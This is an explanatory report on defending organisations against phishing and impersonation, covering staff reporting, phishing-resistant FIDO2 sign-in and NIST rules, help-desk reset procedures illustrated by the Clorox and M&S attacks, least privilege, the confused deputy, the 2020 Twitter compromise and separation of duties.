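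Speed is the weak point of staff reporting, because some people click quickly too. In Rozema and Davis's study, the median report took 21 minutes. Only nine of the 17 test emails that drew both clicks and reports were reported before anyone clicked. For those nine, the first report typically came about half an hour before the first click, so a security team that reads its reports twice a day would waste that time.

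Reporting is also much less useful against an attack on one person. If a criminal sends a false invoice to a single clerk, no colleague has a copy to report if the clerk doesn't notice the fraud. Staff also need a quick way to report suspicious phone calls, since a button in the email program won't help with those.

### Blame and the compliance budget

In *Users Are Not the Enemy* (1999), a study of how office workers handled passwords, Anne Adams and Angela Sasse concluded that much insecure behaviour came from rules that did not fit people's work rather than from carelessness. Staff wrote passwords down or chose weak ones largely because they had too many and had to keep changing them. Security departments told them little about the actual threats, so the rules seemed pointless as well as awkward.

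Adam Beautement, Angela Sasse and Mike Wonham argued in *The Compliance Budget* (2008) that employees will put only limited effort into security tasks that do nothing for their own work. Each new demand uses up some of that budget. Once it is gone, people comply only if it is easy or somebody makes them, and they start looking for ways round the rules.

Checking emails carefully takes more staff time than a security department may realise. Suppose a firm tells its 500 staff to inspect every email, and each person spends an extra ten seconds on each of 100 emails a day. That is about 17 minutes per person, or nearly 140 working hours a day across the firm. Staff will not keep this up, and it is reasonable for them to stop.

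Some evidence favours consequences for mistakes. In the 2024 follow-up, a warning copied to the manager reduced repeat failures. At the university Hydari and colleagues studied, the security team wanted tougher penalties for people who kept clicking. But the only threat in the follow-up was more training, and its design could not separate the effect of the threat from that of the reminder. The follow-up therefore offers little support for docking pay or dismissing people.

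The best argument against punishment is that employees who expect to lose their jobs have a good reason not to report their mistakes. Of the staff who fell for a test in the first study and saw no training page, only 6% reported the email straight away. Nearly all of those who did also ticked a box to say that they had opened the link or attachment. Such admissions are very valuable, because a bank may still be able to freeze a payment if it hears soon enough. None of these studies tested whether punishment makes people hide real mistakes, but an employer would be unwise to assume that it doesn't.

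### What to ask of staff

A firm with a limited compliance budget should use it on a few decisions where a mistake is expensive, such as changing a supplier's bank details, paying a new account or resetting a password for someone on the phone. For each one, staff need a fixed procedure that applies however genuine the request seems. They then have to recognise a type of request, which is much easier than recognising a lie. A procedure also makes it easier to refuse, because a clerk can tell the finance director that she has to call back before paying anyone new without accusing him of being an impostor. Filters and phishing-resistant sign-in can deal with many of the remaining messages without staff having to judge them.

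Reporting should take one click, and staff should report when in doubt, since an automatic check can remove most false alarms. Rewards seem unnecessary. In the follow-up study, the company offered a box of chocolates for a correct report, and staff reported no more than before. Somebody in the security team also needs the authority to delete a reported email from every inbox immediately.

Managers should not penalise honest mistakes, and they should say so in advance. UC San Diego Health told its staff that test results would not affect their employment. A firm can still discipline someone who sells a password or deliberately bypasses a payment rule.

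Finally, a firm should stop sending genuine messages that look like phishing. The most successful lures in San Diego imitated ordinary notices about holidays and the dress code. In Tóth and colleagues' study, a fake request from HR to update personal information fooled 10.8% of recipients. If the real HR department regularly emails links and asks staff to log in, they have no sensible way to tell real requests from fake ones, and every genuine notice gives them practice at clicking. HR could instead leave out the link and ask staff to open the personnel site from their own bookmark.

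Lain and colleagues suggest replacing some surprise phishing tests with announced drills, in which an email says that it is an exercise and asks the reader to report it. A drill reminds all staff about phishing, including the large majority who would never have clicked in a surprise test and so would never have seen its training page. It also gives them practice with the reporting button, but it cannot measure how many people a real attack would fool.

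## Sign-in and account recovery when staff may be deceived

In the San Diego hospital trial, about 30% of trained staff clicked on the email about vacation policy. If the link had led to a copy of the hospital's sign-in page, some would have entered any information requested. Training alone won't stop this, but an employer can choose a sign-in method that gives employees nothing to type that an attacker could use.

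### What a deceived employee can give away

A password works for anyone who knows it. Once an employee types hers into a fake site or reads it to a caller claiming to be from IT, a criminal can sign in as her until somebody changes it.

Many firms therefore ask for a second proof of identity, such as a six-digit code that arrives by text message or that an app generates. The code works once and soon expires, so a criminal can't keep it for later. However, a fake site can pass the password and the code to the real one within seconds, and the real site can't detect who typed them. *Digital Identity Guidelines* (Temoshok, Fenton and colleagues, 2025), the sign-in standard of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), does not count any typed code as phishing-resistant, because nothing ties the code to the session in which the employee meant to use it. A criminal may also obtain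 texted codes by persuading the phone company to move the employee's number to another SIM card.

With an approval prompt, the employee confirms a sign-in by pressing "yes" on her phone. If she has just entered her password on a fake site, she will expect the prompt and approve it. Other employees approve prompts they did not trigger, because the prompts keep coming or a caller tells them to. Some apps require the employee to copy a number from the sign-in screen, which prevents absent-minded approvals, but an attacker can still give her the number through a fake site or over the phone.

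All these methods work only if the employee notices that something is wrong. Temoshok and colleagues define phishing resistance as the ability of the sign-in method itself to keep secrets and valid codes from an impostor site "without relying on the vigilance of the claimant", the person signing in.

### How a FIDO2 sign-in works

FIDO2 is a set of specifications for signing in with a cryptographic key instead of a secret the employee types. WebAuthn is the part that browsers and websites use. The key is stored on an authenticator, which may be a small USB device or a chip inside a phone or laptop. Many companies call this credential a passkey.

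The method uses a pair of keys. The private key signs messages, and the matching public key can check the signatures but cannot produce them.

1. **Registration.** The employee signs in by some existing method and connects her authenticator. It creates a new key pair for that site alone, keeps the private key and sends the site the public one.
2. **Challenge.** When she next signs in, the site sends her browser a long random number that it will accept only once.
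3. **Binding to the address.** The browser notes the address of the site it is really connected to. It lets the site ask only for keys that belong to its own domain.
4. **Signature.** The employee touches the authenticator, and usually enters a PIN or gives a fingerprint. The authenticator then signs the challenge and the address together.
5. **Verification.** The site checks the signature with the stored public key. It also checks that the challenge is the one it has just sent and that the address is its own.

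Leaving out a few technical fields, the signature is:

signature = Sign(private key, hash(domain) followed by hash(challenge, full address))

A hash is a short fingerprint of some data, which changes if the data changes.

Suppose a convincing email sends the employee to a copy of the payroll site at a slightly different address, and the criminals pass on a genuine challenge from the real site. Her browser looks for a key that belongs to the fake domain and finds none, so it produces no signature. If she had registered a key with the fake site, it would be a different key, and the signed address would also be wrong. The criminals can't reuse an old signature, because the real site has since issued a new challenge. The employee also can't read the private key out to a caller, because she never sees it.

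NIST calls this arrangement verifier name binding and accepts it as phishing-resistant. It also accepts channel binding, which US government smart cards use, and rates it as slightly more secure. Channel binding ties the signature to one encrypted connection, so it works even against an impostor who has obtained a certificate in the real site's name.

The best-known result from a large employer dates from 2018, when Google told the security journalist Brian Krebs that it had had no reported or confirmed takeovers of work accounts since it began requiring security keys in early 2017. It had more than 85,000 employees at the time. Google reported this result itself, had no comparison group, and could count only the takeovers it knew about. The result is still more persuasive than a similar claim about a training course would be, because the steps above explain why stolen passwords and codes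 should stop working.

### What NIST requires

NIST (2025) published its current guidelines in July 2025, the first major revision since 2017. Federal agencies must follow them, and private firms may choose to. The guidelines set three authentication assurance levels (AALs).

| Level | Proof of identity | Phishing resistance | Longest time before signing in again |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL1 | One factor is enough | Optional | 30 days (recommended) |
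| AAL2 | Two factors | The service must offer it | 24 hours, or 1 hour idle (recommended) |
| AAL3 | Two factors, including a key that nobody can copy off the device | Compulsory | 12 hours (compulsory), or 15 minutes idle (recommended) |

The middle level, AAL2, matters for most offices. The FIDO Alliance, the industry group behind FIDO2, had complained that the earlier edition gave codes and approval prompts the same weight at AAL2 as cryptographic keys. NIST has partly addressed this by requiring federal agencies to make their staff, contractors and partners use phishing-resistant sign-in for federal systems. But a private firm can satisfy AAL2 by offering phishing-resistant sign-in while most of its staff still type codes. A manager who hears that a system "meets AAL2" should therefore ask how many people use the phishing-resistant option and whether the others could be required to.

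NIST also puts codes sent by text message or phone call in a restricted category. An organisation that still accepts them has to offer an alternative, warn users about the risk and plan for when NIST no longer allows them.

At AAL3, NIST rules out passkeys that synchronise between a person's devices, because synchronising means copying the private key. However, an employee who loses her phone can carry on working from her laptop if her passkey is synchronised, instead of going through account recovery because her only key was on the phone. If the firm's recovery procedure is weak, synchronised passkeys may well be safer overall for ordinary staff.

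### Getting in without a fake site

Tying credentials to a website defeats fake sites, but attackers can still get into an account in other ways. Biometric Update, a trade publication, overstates the protection when it claims that this makes remote attacks useless.

The simplest way around a security key is a weaker sign-in method that the account still accepts. If the sign-in page lets people "try another way" and accepts a texted code, a criminal will choose the code, however good the key is. The remedy is to switch off codes for everyone who has a key and give each person a second key as a backup. NIST likewise recommends that services encourage users to keep at least two means of signing in.

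Enrolling a new device needs the same care, because a criminal who adds his own key to an account can sign in normally from then on. NIST's rules require the account holder to sign in before adding an authenticator. She must do so at the highest level the account supports or the highest level at which she will use the new device, whichever is lower. A stolen password and code could meet that requirement on an AAL2 account that still accepts codes. A firm can be stricter and accept a new key only from someone who has just signed in with an existing one. New staff can enrol their first key in person.

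Temoshok and colleagues warn that criminals may trick people into entering or giving away the short code that links a new device to an account. They require the code to expire within ten minutes and forbid sending it by email. The service must also tell the account holder about the new device through a separate route and explain what to do if she did not add it.

An attacker who steals a session does not need to sign in. After someone signs in, the site gives her browser a session cookie, a temporary secret that saves her from signing in again for every page. Malicious software on her computer may copy the cookie, and whoever holds the copy can act as her until it expires. Short time limits help, as does asking for the key again before a sensitive change such as new bank details. A newer technique, device-bound session credentials, makes the browser prove that it holds a key stored on the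 original machine, so a copied cookie alone is not enough. Temoshok and colleagues still describe the specification as emerging.

Malicious apps exploit genuine sign-ins. An employee signs in to the real site with her real key, then presses "allow" when an app requests permission to read her email. The site gives the app an access token, which may stay valid long after she has signed out. Employers can let staff connect only apps that the IT department has approved, and can regularly cancel unused permissions. The harm an approved app or an intruder can still do depends on what the account can access.

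An employee may reach a dozen applications through one central sign-in, but each application keeps its own session, and closing the central one does not close the others. After an account takeover, the security team needs to end the sessions in every application, cancel access tokens and remove any authenticator the employee doesn't recognise, because changing her password may do none of these.

### The help desk as another way to sign in

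People lose phones and forget PINs, so every firm needs a way to restore access. A help desk that can reset a password and register a new phone is in effect another sign-in page where an employee does the checking. If a caller can obtain the finance director's account this way in ten minutes, strong keys for the other 499 staff make little difference.

NIST's recovery rules are weaker than its sign-in rules. To recover an AAL2 account, a person can present two recovery codes of different types, present one code with an authenticator she still has, or repeat the original identity check. Each code may be one she saved at enrolment, one the service sends to her registered address, or one it sends to a trusted contact. A persuasive caller can get an employee to read out a recovery code, just as he can a sign-in code. The same methods can restore an AAL3 account, unless the holder originally proved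 her identity at NIST's strictest level, in person. NIST lets a service add other methods, such as recovery through an agent, if the service documents a risk analysis.

A lawsuit over a 2023 attack on Clorox, an American maker of household products, shows how much access a help desk can give away. Cognizant, an IT services company, had run Clorox's help desk since 2013. According to *Clorox Sues Cognizant After Hack Exposes Lapses in Identity Verification* (Today's General Counsel, 2025), the desk handled both passwords and multifactor authentication. Clorox required it to check callers through an internal identity system and to notify the relevant people after any reset.

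Clorox alleges that a criminal simply phoned and asked for credentials. Insurance Journal's *Lawsuit Says Clorox Hackers Got Passwords Simply by Asking* (2025) describes three partial transcripts in the complaint, in which support staff reset passwords without checking who was calling. In one, the caller says he can't connect because he has no password, and the agent offers to give him one. CPO Magazine reports that one call for which Clorox supplied a transcript took place on 11 August. Security Boulevard's *Cognizant Agents Gave Hackers Passwords, Clorox Says in Lawsuit* (2025) quotes Clorox's claim that the agents were "not duped by any elaborate ploy".

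Clorox is seeking about $380 million. CPO Magazine attributes $49 million of that to direct remediation. The rest includes lost sales and reputational damage, which are harder to measure and more open to dispute.

Cognizant denies responsibility, saying that Clorox hired it for a narrow set of help-desk services, which it performed reasonably, and that it did not manage Clorox's cybersecurity. According to Distribution Strategy Group, Cognizant also called Clorox's internal security system "inept" for failing to contain the attack. The two accounts could both be partly right. If the transcripts are accurate, the help desk failed at its own task, but a few resets should not be enough to paralyse a large company.

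No court has yet decided who is right. Atkins (2026), in *Cognizant Must Face Clorox's $380M Suit Over Login Sharing*, reported in March 2026 that a California judge had thrown out a claim of intentional misrepresentation and let most of the case continue. The 2013 contract capped damages, but the law firm Hunton explains in *Can You Bypass a Liability Cap?* that the cap had exceptions for gross negligence and data obligations. The judge therefore declined to strike out the $380 million claim at this early stage. When other firms outsource a help desk, the contract may determine who pays for a bad reset, but the customer still has to deal with the attack.

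Intruders entered the systems of the British retailer Marks & Spencer on 17 April 2025, and the company discovered them two days later. In the House of Commons' *Oral evidence* (2025), its chairman, Archie Norman, told a parliamentary sub-committee in July that the intruders did not just turn up and ask for a password change but "appeared as an individual, with their details". A third party was involved, and Claims Journal's *M&S Says April Cyberattack Caused by Third-Party Impersonation* (2025) reports that the intruders impersonated one of the retailer's third-party users. Norman's description names neither the third party nor the person deceived, so it does not establish that a help desk was at fault.

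Norman listed two-factor authentication and password controls among the precautions a company should have. He argued that a retailer with 50,000 people on its systems must still assume that somebody will get in, since an attacker "has only to be lucky once". M&S stopped selling online for nearly seven weeks, according to Claims Journal's *UK Companies Should Have to Disclose Major Cyberattacks, M&S Says* (2025), and estimated the lost profit at £300 million before insurance and other savings. Part of the disruption came from its decision to shut systems down as a defence. The company said more than half of its systems were unaffected at the height of the attack.

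The choice of questions to ask a caller should depend on how much an impostor may already know. Insurance Journal reports that the agents skipped checks such as asking for an employee number or a manager's name. Those questions might have stopped the caller in the Clorox transcripts. They would be much less use against someone who already has an employee's details, which may come from a networking site, an earlier data breach or a friendly call to reception.

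### A sound reset procedure

A help-desk agent should follow the same steps however genuine a caller sounds. Criminals can now clone voices, so even a familiar voice is poor evidence of identity. NIST forbids automated voice recognition as part of signing in, and there is no reason to put more trust in an agent's recognition of a voice.

For most staff, a reasonable procedure would run as follows:

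1. The agent opens a request and ends the call. If an earlier caller has failed the checks for the same account, the agent sees a warning.
2. The employee provides evidence that an outsider cannot look up. The best is a second key or a saved recovery code, which she enters on the firm's own site and never reads out. Failing that, she shows her pass and photo ID at an office.
3. If she can do neither, the agent rings her on the number in the personnel file, provided that nobody has changed it recently. If her phone is what she has lost, the agent contacts her manager through the company directory, and the manager speaks to her and confirms the request.
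4. The system sends a notice to every address on file for her, and to her manager, with a quick way to cancel the reset.
5. After any waiting period, she gets temporary access that allows her only to enrol a new key. The system cancels the lost key and closes her old sessions.

The manager has to do more than press "approve", or the confirmation becomes another prompt to accept without checking. Asking about yesterday's meeting is better than asking about a job title. The notice should go to several addresses because a criminal may already control one of them. NIST requires services to support at least two notification addresses and to send a notice after every account recovery.

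Administrators' accounts need stricter recovery rules because one of them may be able to reset everyone else's. A firm could refuse to restore these accounts by phone and require the administrator to appear in person before two colleagues who do not report to her. Ordinary help-desk agents should not have the system permissions to reset an administrator's account. The same rules make sense for the few people who can release large payments.

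A waiting period gives the real account holder time to see the notice. A firm should count it in working hours, because a notice sent just before a holiday may go unread for days. The M&S intruders, for example, got in on the Thursday before Easter. Waiting helps little if the only notice goes to the mailbox that the employee is locked out of.

The reset software should enforce these steps, because a written rule depends on every agent following it every time. If agents skip the checks on 5% of calls and impostors make 20 attempts in a year, the chance that at least one attempt avoids the checks is 1 − 0.95^20, or about 64%. If the reset button stays inactive until the system has recorded the evidence, a kind or hurried agent cannot make an exception. This would also have mattered at Clorox, which alleges that the desk ignored existing procedures.

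Suspending an account should be much easier than restoring one. An employee who thinks she has given her password to a criminal needs to be able to suspend her account at once, perhaps from a borrowed phone. NIST asks for only one factor from someone who reports a lost or stolen authenticator. A prankster could abuse this to lock a colleague out, but Temoshok and colleagues judge that failing to cancel a compromised authenticator usually does more harm than cancelling one by mistake.

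### The cost of locking people out

Nearly all callers who say they are locked out are telling the truth, so strict checks mostly burden honest staff. To illustrate with round figures, if the 500-person firm handles 600 resets a year and the new checks take half an hour of staff time each, at £40 an hour, they cost 600 × 0.5 × £40 = £12,000 a year. If an account takeover would cost the firm £1 million on average, the checks pay for themselves by reducing the yearly chance of one by 1.2 percentage points.

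A waiting period is harder to justify if it applies to all staff. If each locked-out employee loses four hours of work, 600 resets cost £96,000 a year, and the delay would have to reduce the chance of a takeover by a further 9.6 percentage points to break even. Applying it only to administrators and payment staff, who might need 24 resets a year between them, lowers the cost to £3,840 and the break-even reduction to about 0.4 points. A criminal could also do the most damage with these accounts.

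Reducing the number of resets is cheaper still. If each employee has a 5% chance of losing a key in a given year, a firm of 500 that issues one key each can expect 25 people to need recovery. With two keys each and independent losses, the expected number is 500 × 0.05 × 0.05, or about one. But if people keep both keys on the same ring, they will lose them together, and the number goes back up to 25. The spare should therefore stay at home or in a locked drawer.

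Some staff who are locked out of their accounts need access urgently. A hospital doctor who loses her phone during a night shift needs patient records within minutes, and if the official route is too slow, a colleague will lend her an account. The hospital could let the senior person on duty identify her face to face and issue access that expires at the end of the shift. It needs to set up this route in advance, with its own checks and notices, because an impostor will also claim an emergency.

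## Limiting what one account can do

A criminal who gets into an employee's account, despite strong sign-in and a careful help desk, can do whatever that account can do. A criminal who talks the employee into acting for him can do the same without signing in. Least privilege, one of Saltzer and Schroeder's design principles, limits what each account can reach and how long it keeps that access. This reduces exposure, which is the most a firm can lose through one deceived person or compromised account before someone stops the attack, although employees remain just as easy to deceive.

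### How an access decision works

An access decision depends on four things:

- Subject: who is asking, such as a clerk in accounts.
- Action: what she wants to do, such as change a bank account number.
- Object: what she wants to do it to, such as one supplier's record.
- Context: the circumstances, such as the time, the device and the amount of money.

If access rules didn't depend on context, a firm could write them all in one table. Sinclair and Smith, in *Preventative Directions For Insider Threat Mitigation Via Access Control*, describe the standard form, with a row for each subject, a column for each object and the permitted actions in each cell. Least privilege means permitting as few actions as possible in each cell. However, a firm with 500 staff and 2,000 files and applications would have a million cells to fill in.

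Role-based access control makes permissions manageable by assigning them to jobs instead of named people. With 30 roles, the permissions table shrinks to 60,000 cells, plus a list of who holds which role. When a clerk moves to payroll, an administrator changes her role, which removes her old permissions.

Defining the roles is the hard part. A firm can study what each job involves, which is slow, or use software to group people who already have similar permissions, which is quick but can build existing mistakes into the roles. Some of the companies that worked with Sinclair and Smith reorganised so often that roles based on a careful study would have been out of date before the study was finished. In *Real-World Access Control*, the security writer Bruce Schneier complained that most organisations did not use role-based access at all, despite years of academic papers and products.

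Some permissions are too dangerous to grant permanently. With temporary elevation, an employee requests extra access for a particular task and loses it after a set time. An administrator who needs full control of the payroll server for two hours a week would then have it for about 1% of the week. This helps only if the request needs something beyond the account itself, such as a manager's agreement or a touch of a security key, because otherwise a criminal who has taken over the account can request the elevation too.

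Administrators should also have an ordinary account for email and browsing and a separate one for changing systems. The administrator account has no mailbox, so a phishing email can't reach it directly. But if the administrator uses both on the same laptop, malicious software that arrives through the ordinary account can reach the administrator account once she signs in to it.

### From network segments to zero trust

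Network segmentation divides a firm's network into parts and restricts the traffic between them. A computer in the accounts department might reach the payment system but not the servers that hold product designs, so an intruder on that computer can't reach those servers directly. Segmentation doesn't protect computers in the same segment from each other, and it is less suited to staff who work from home on applications that other companies host.

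Zero trust is a design in which users gain no trust from being on the office network. The usual reference is NIST's *Zero Trust Architecture* (Special Publication 800-207), by Rose, Borchert and colleagues (2020). The system checks the user and the device before it opens a session with any resource. NIST's *Implementing a Zero Trust Architecture* (2023) says the check may consider factors including the user's role, location and consistency of behaviour, the health of the device and the sensitivity of the resource. The assessment continues during the session.

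NIST and 24 collaborators later built 19 example systems from commercially available technology. These systems are good evidence that firms can buy the parts, but they do not show how many attacks the design stops.

Zero trust should work best against a criminal who signs in as the clerk from an unfamiliar computer. It is much weaker when he deceives the clerk into making the change herself, because she is the right person, on her own laptop, at her usual desk, doing something she does every week. The only remaining protection is a limit on what she can do.

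### A payments clerk's permissions

Suppose a clerk at the 500-person firm moved from payroll to supplier payments two years ago. Her manager lists everything her account can do and asks whether her current job needs each item.

| Permission | Why she has it | After the review |
|---|---|---|
| Read and enter supplier invoices | Her job | Keep |
| Pay invoices of up to £250,000 each | Copied from her predecessor, a manager | Keep, up to £10,000 each |
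| Add suppliers and change their bank details and phone numbers | Convenient when the team was small | Remove; two colleagues maintain the supplier file |
| Read payroll records for all 500 staff | Left over from her last job | Remove |
| Export the whole supplier file | Default setting | Remove; she can look up one supplier at a time |
| Install software on her laptop | Default setting | Remove |

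Before the review, a criminal who took over her account could invent a supplier, pay it £250,000 several times and copy every employee's salary details. After the review, he could pay only accounts already on file. He could pay a genuine supplier twice, but the firm would usually get that money back. To steal money, he would first have to deceive one of the two colleagues who maintain the supplier file into entering his own account number.

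Because of the review, the clerk also can't enter new bank details. If the attacker sends her a false invoice with a new account number, she has to pass the request on, even if she believes it.

If the criminal controls the clerk's account, he can still read invoices to find out which suppliers are due money, then write to the two colleagues from her real mailbox. The clerk can also still enter an invoice and pay it, which separation of duties is meant to prevent. Under the new arrangement, nobody can update the file when both colleagues are away. Granting a third person temporary access during those weeks would solve this without giving the whole team permanent access.

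### The confused deputy

Even a short list of permissions leaves a problem, because an outsider may induce someone to use a permission she needs. The programmer Norm Hardy, in *The Confused Deputy* (1988), described a case from Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Its customers used a compiler, a program that translates source code into a form the computer can run. A customer could name a file for the compiler's debugging information. The compiler also recorded statistics in a separate file, so Tymshare had given it permission to write in that file's directory.

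The company kept its billing records in a directory that the compiler could write to. One customer learned the name of the billing file and gave it to the compiler as the place for his debugging output. The customer had no permission to write to that file, but the compiler did, so it overwrote the records.

The operating system correctly identified the compiler as the source of the request, and the compiler had permission to write there. But the system didn't check whose authority the compiler was using. The compiler, which in Hardy's words "serves two masters", had no way to use Tymshare's authority for the statistics and the customer's for the debugging output.

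Hardy considered making the compiler check file names but rejected the idea. Other files besides the billing file were sensitive, a list of them would need updating whenever someone added another, and some users might have a legitimate reason to write in that directory. Tymshare added a command that let a program choose between its two authorities, but some programs soon turned out to need more than two.

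He preferred capabilities, which are unforgeable references that both identify an object and give permission to use it. The compiler would hold a capability for its statistics file. Customers who wanted debugging output would have to supply a capability for the output file, and they couldn't choose the billing records because they had never had a capability for them.

*ACLs Don't* (2009), from HP Laboratories, argues more generally that access control lists, which record who may use each object, cannot reliably give the right answer when a request passes through more than two parties. The final check lacks information about the earlier parties. The same flaw makes some attacks on websites possible. For example, a malicious page can cause an employee's browser to send a request to a payroll site where she is already signed in. The site receives the request from a genuine session, although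 she never meant to make it.

Rajani, Garg and Rezk proved in *On access control, capabilities, their equivalence, and confused deputy attacks* that access control systems and capabilities are fundamentally different, even though access control lists and capabilities can look like two ways of recording the same table of permissions.

A help-desk agent is in much the same position as the compiler. She has her employer's authority to reset accounts, and she acts on requests from callers. Checking that she is a genuine agent reveals nothing about whether the caller is entitled to the reset. (An AI agent with its user's permissions that reads a stranger's email has the same problem.)

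Few offices can rebuild their software around capabilities, but they can tie authority to a particular request. The agent could be allowed to reset one account, once, after the system has recorded that employee's proof of identity, instead of having a standing right to reset any of 500 accounts. A payments clerk could be allowed to pay £4,200 for a specific purchase order, to the account number fixed when the firm placed the order. She would then be unable to pay an invoice that matches no order, or to send the money to a different account.

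This moves the decision earlier, when there may be more time and better evidence. Someone still has to make the decision, though, and a criminal who can deceive whoever creates the purchase order will get a valid permission.

### The Twitter compromise of 2020

In July 2020 hackers took over the Twitter accounts of Barack Obama, Joe Biden, Elon Musk and others to advertise a bitcoin scam. The New York State Department of Financial Services, which regulates several of the cryptocurrency companies affected, investigated the attack. *Superintendent Linda Lacewell Announces Release of New York State Department of Financial Services' report* (Cooley, 2020) and SecurityWeek's *Twitter Hack* describe its findings.

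On 14 July the hackers phoned several Twitter employees and claimed to be from the company's IT department. They offered help with the VPN, the software staff used to connect from home, which often had problems after the sudden move to remote work. They used personal details about the employees to sound genuine. Some employees reported the calls to Twitter's fraud team, but at least one believed the callers.

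The hackers directed employees to a fake sign-in page and entered the stolen details on the real one. According to Cooley, this triggered Twitter's two-factor check, and some employees responded to it. SecurityWeek instead describes a fake notification from the phishing page, but Twitter also said the attackers got through its two-factor check. In all, four employees gave up their credentials.

The first victim did not have access to the tools that control users' accounts, so least privilege had worked up to this point and the hackers needed a second deception. But the victim's account still let them look around Twitter's internal systems and find out who did have access. The next day they targeted those employees, including some who handled sensitive legal requests. Twitter's *An update on our security incident* (2020) reports that the hackers targeted 130 accounts. Of these, they tweeted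 from 45, opened the private messages of 36 and downloaded the data of seven. They made about $118,000.

Two former Twitter employees told Reuters that more than 1,000 employees and contractors had been able to use the tools earlier that year, according to Menn, Paul and Satter's *Sources Say More Than 1,000 People at Twitter Had Ability to Aid Hack* (2020). Twitter declined to comment on the number, and its statement described access as "strictly limited" and available only for valid business reasons. Both accounts could be accurate, because a company that supports users around the world can easily have valid business reasons to give a thousand people access.

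If each person with access to the tools has a 1% chance of falling for a call, and the hackers have time to ring them all, the hackers are almost certain to succeed when 1,000 people have access. Their chance is still 63% with 100 people and 18% with 20. (This again assumes independent responses.) A modest cut in the number of people with access would therefore have made little difference.

Twitter had already restricted access to national leaders' accounts to a much smaller group after a rogue employee briefly deleted Donald Trump's account. Menn and colleagues suggest that this could explain why the hackers took over Biden's account but not Trump's. This is plausible, although the hackers may not have tried to take over Trump's.

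After the attack, Twitter sharply reduced access to its tools and warned that it would be slower to answer support requests and reports of abusive tweets. It later described stricter checks on staff with access, a rule that staff must have a specific reason to view customer data, and better detection of suspicious activity. It also sped up a move to security keys. InfoQ (2021) reports that about 90% of staff had enrolled a key by the time Twitter switched off the older authentication method for internal systems. But Twitter would not tell Reuters whether the number of people with access to the tools had fallen.

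Cooley concludes that regular training is critical, but the phishing trials give little reason to expect much from it. I think the more serious weakness was that so many people had access.

### Why permissions accumulate

People notice immediately when they lack a permission they need, because they can't do their work, but nobody notices the ones they no longer need. Staff change jobs and keep their old access, projects end without anyone closing the shared folders, and managers ask IT to give a new employee the same access as a colleague, including permissions left over from the colleague's previous jobs.

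One person in financial services told Sinclair and Smith that nobody at the firm knew who had access to what, or why. Sinclair later studied 52 people at four financial, software and healthcare companies and, in *Access Control In and For the Real World* (2013), called current practice "dysfunctional at best". Four companies are too few to represent all employers, but the finding is consistent with the earlier accounts.

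In an access review, a manager looks through each employee's permissions and removes the unnecessary ones. If she has 20 staff with 60 permissions each, she has 1,200 lines to check, which takes over three hours at ten seconds a line. Many of the permissions will have names that mean nothing to her. She knows that removing the wrong one will stop someone working, and that approving everything will cause no immediate trouble. She will very likely approve nearly everything.

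A review is more useful if it shows when each person last used a permission and how many colleagues in the same job have it, which Sinclair and Smith list among the things companies may want to know. The manager can then concentrate on the few unusual entries. She also needs to be the right person to judge them, and some organisations struggled to decide who that was. In a hospital, for instance, one manager may know what doctors need and another what nurses need.

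Even a perfect annual review leaves an unneeded permission in place for six months on average. Expiry dates work faster. For example, a firm could cancel any permission unused for 90 days, as long as staff can quickly get back the ones they need only at the end of the financial year. The most valuable step is probably to remove old access on the day someone changes jobs, when their manager still remembers what the old job involved.

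### When the rules are too tight

An employee with too little access will often find another way to get the work done. Sinclair and Smith collected examples from several industries:

- An oil refinery required a password to enter its control room, and someone had written the password on the door so that anybody could get in to shut things down in a fire.
- A medical practitioner pasted patients' scans into PowerPoint and emailed them to an outside colleague, against the rules, because she had no other efficient way to get a second opinion.
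- The head of information security at a large American corporation spent the first part of each day getting round policies his own group had introduced.
- One organisation installed sensors to sign people out when they walked away from a computer. Staff covered the sensors with polystyrene cups, and the organisation eventually gave up on them.

These are anecdotes, many of them second-hand, and people have good reasons not to admit on the record that they break the rules. The anecdotes show that workarounds happen but not how often.

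Everyone who admitted to Sinclair and Smith that they had shared a password had done so for a reasonable business purpose, such as letting a colleague take over a task. But the colleague can then do everything the account allows, and the firm can't easily withdraw the access or tell who used it. Sharing also makes deception easier, because a caller's request for a login seems ordinary in an office where people often borrow each other's.

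Some organisations give up on restricting access. Several medical institutions allowed every clinician to see every patient's records, because working out who needed which records was too complicated and a patient could die if a clinician was wrongly refused access. That choice is defensible for emergencies, but it means that deceiving one clinician can expose every patient's records.

### Emergency access

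Emergency access, often called "break-glass" access after the fire alarms behind glass, is a compromise between refusing access and giving it to everyone. For example, a doctor who tries to open the record of a patient outside her care sees a warning that this is unusual and that someone will review it. She confirms, gives a brief reason and gets the record at once. The system logs what she does, and the access expires at the end of her shift.

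Someone other than the doctor has to read the log, preferably the next day. If staff use emergency access ten times a day and each review takes six minutes, the reviewer needs an hour a day. At 200 uses a day, the reviewer would need 20 hours, and the reviews would stop. Heavy use usually means that the ordinary rules are too tight, so the hospital should loosen them for whichever group keeps using emergency access.

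The warning deters curious staff better than it deters criminals. Someone who has taken over a doctor's account doesn't care if the doctor's name appears in tomorrow's review, and a caller who has convinced a doctor that a patient is dying has also given her a reason to enter. The system can reduce the damage by opening one record at a time and alerting the reviewer immediately if several requests come from the same account.

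Emergency access also suits some actions better than others. A hospital accepts that staff will look at a few records improperly, because a delay could kill someone. Very few payments are that urgent, and a firm may never recover money sent to a criminal. An accounts department should therefore have an emergency route for restoring a clerk's access to invoices, but not one that lets her pay a new account alone.

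## Separation of duties and approval by two people

After the access review, the payments clerk at the 500-person firm can pay no more than £10,000 at a time, but she can still enter an invoice and pay it herself. A criminal who takes over her account, or tricks her into paying, needs nobody else. Firms usually respond by involving a second person, which they can do in two ways.

Separation of duties divides a sensitive process so that no one can complete it alone. For example, one employee enters an invoice and another pays it. Dual approval, also called the four-eyes principle, requires two people to authorise the same action, as when two managers must both release a payment of £80,000. Because both approvers do the same task, usually from the same page, they are more likely to make the same mistake than people with separated duties, who have different tasks and often different documents.

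### Static and dynamic rules

A static rule prevents any user from holding two conflicting permissions, so someone who can enter invoices can never authorise payments. A dynamic rule allows a user to hold both permissions but not to perform both steps on the same transaction.

*Some Conundrums Concerning Separation of Duty* (Nash and Poland, 1990) compares the two rules in a purchasing department. Each invoice goes through three steps: somebody records it, somebody verifies that the goods arrived at the agreed price, and somebody authorises payment. A static rule would assign these steps to clerks, purchasing officers and supervisors respectively. In real offices, an officer with nothing to do helps enter a backlog of invoices, and a supervisor verifies a complicated one herself. But the officer never verifies an invoice she entered, and the supervisor never authorises one she verified.

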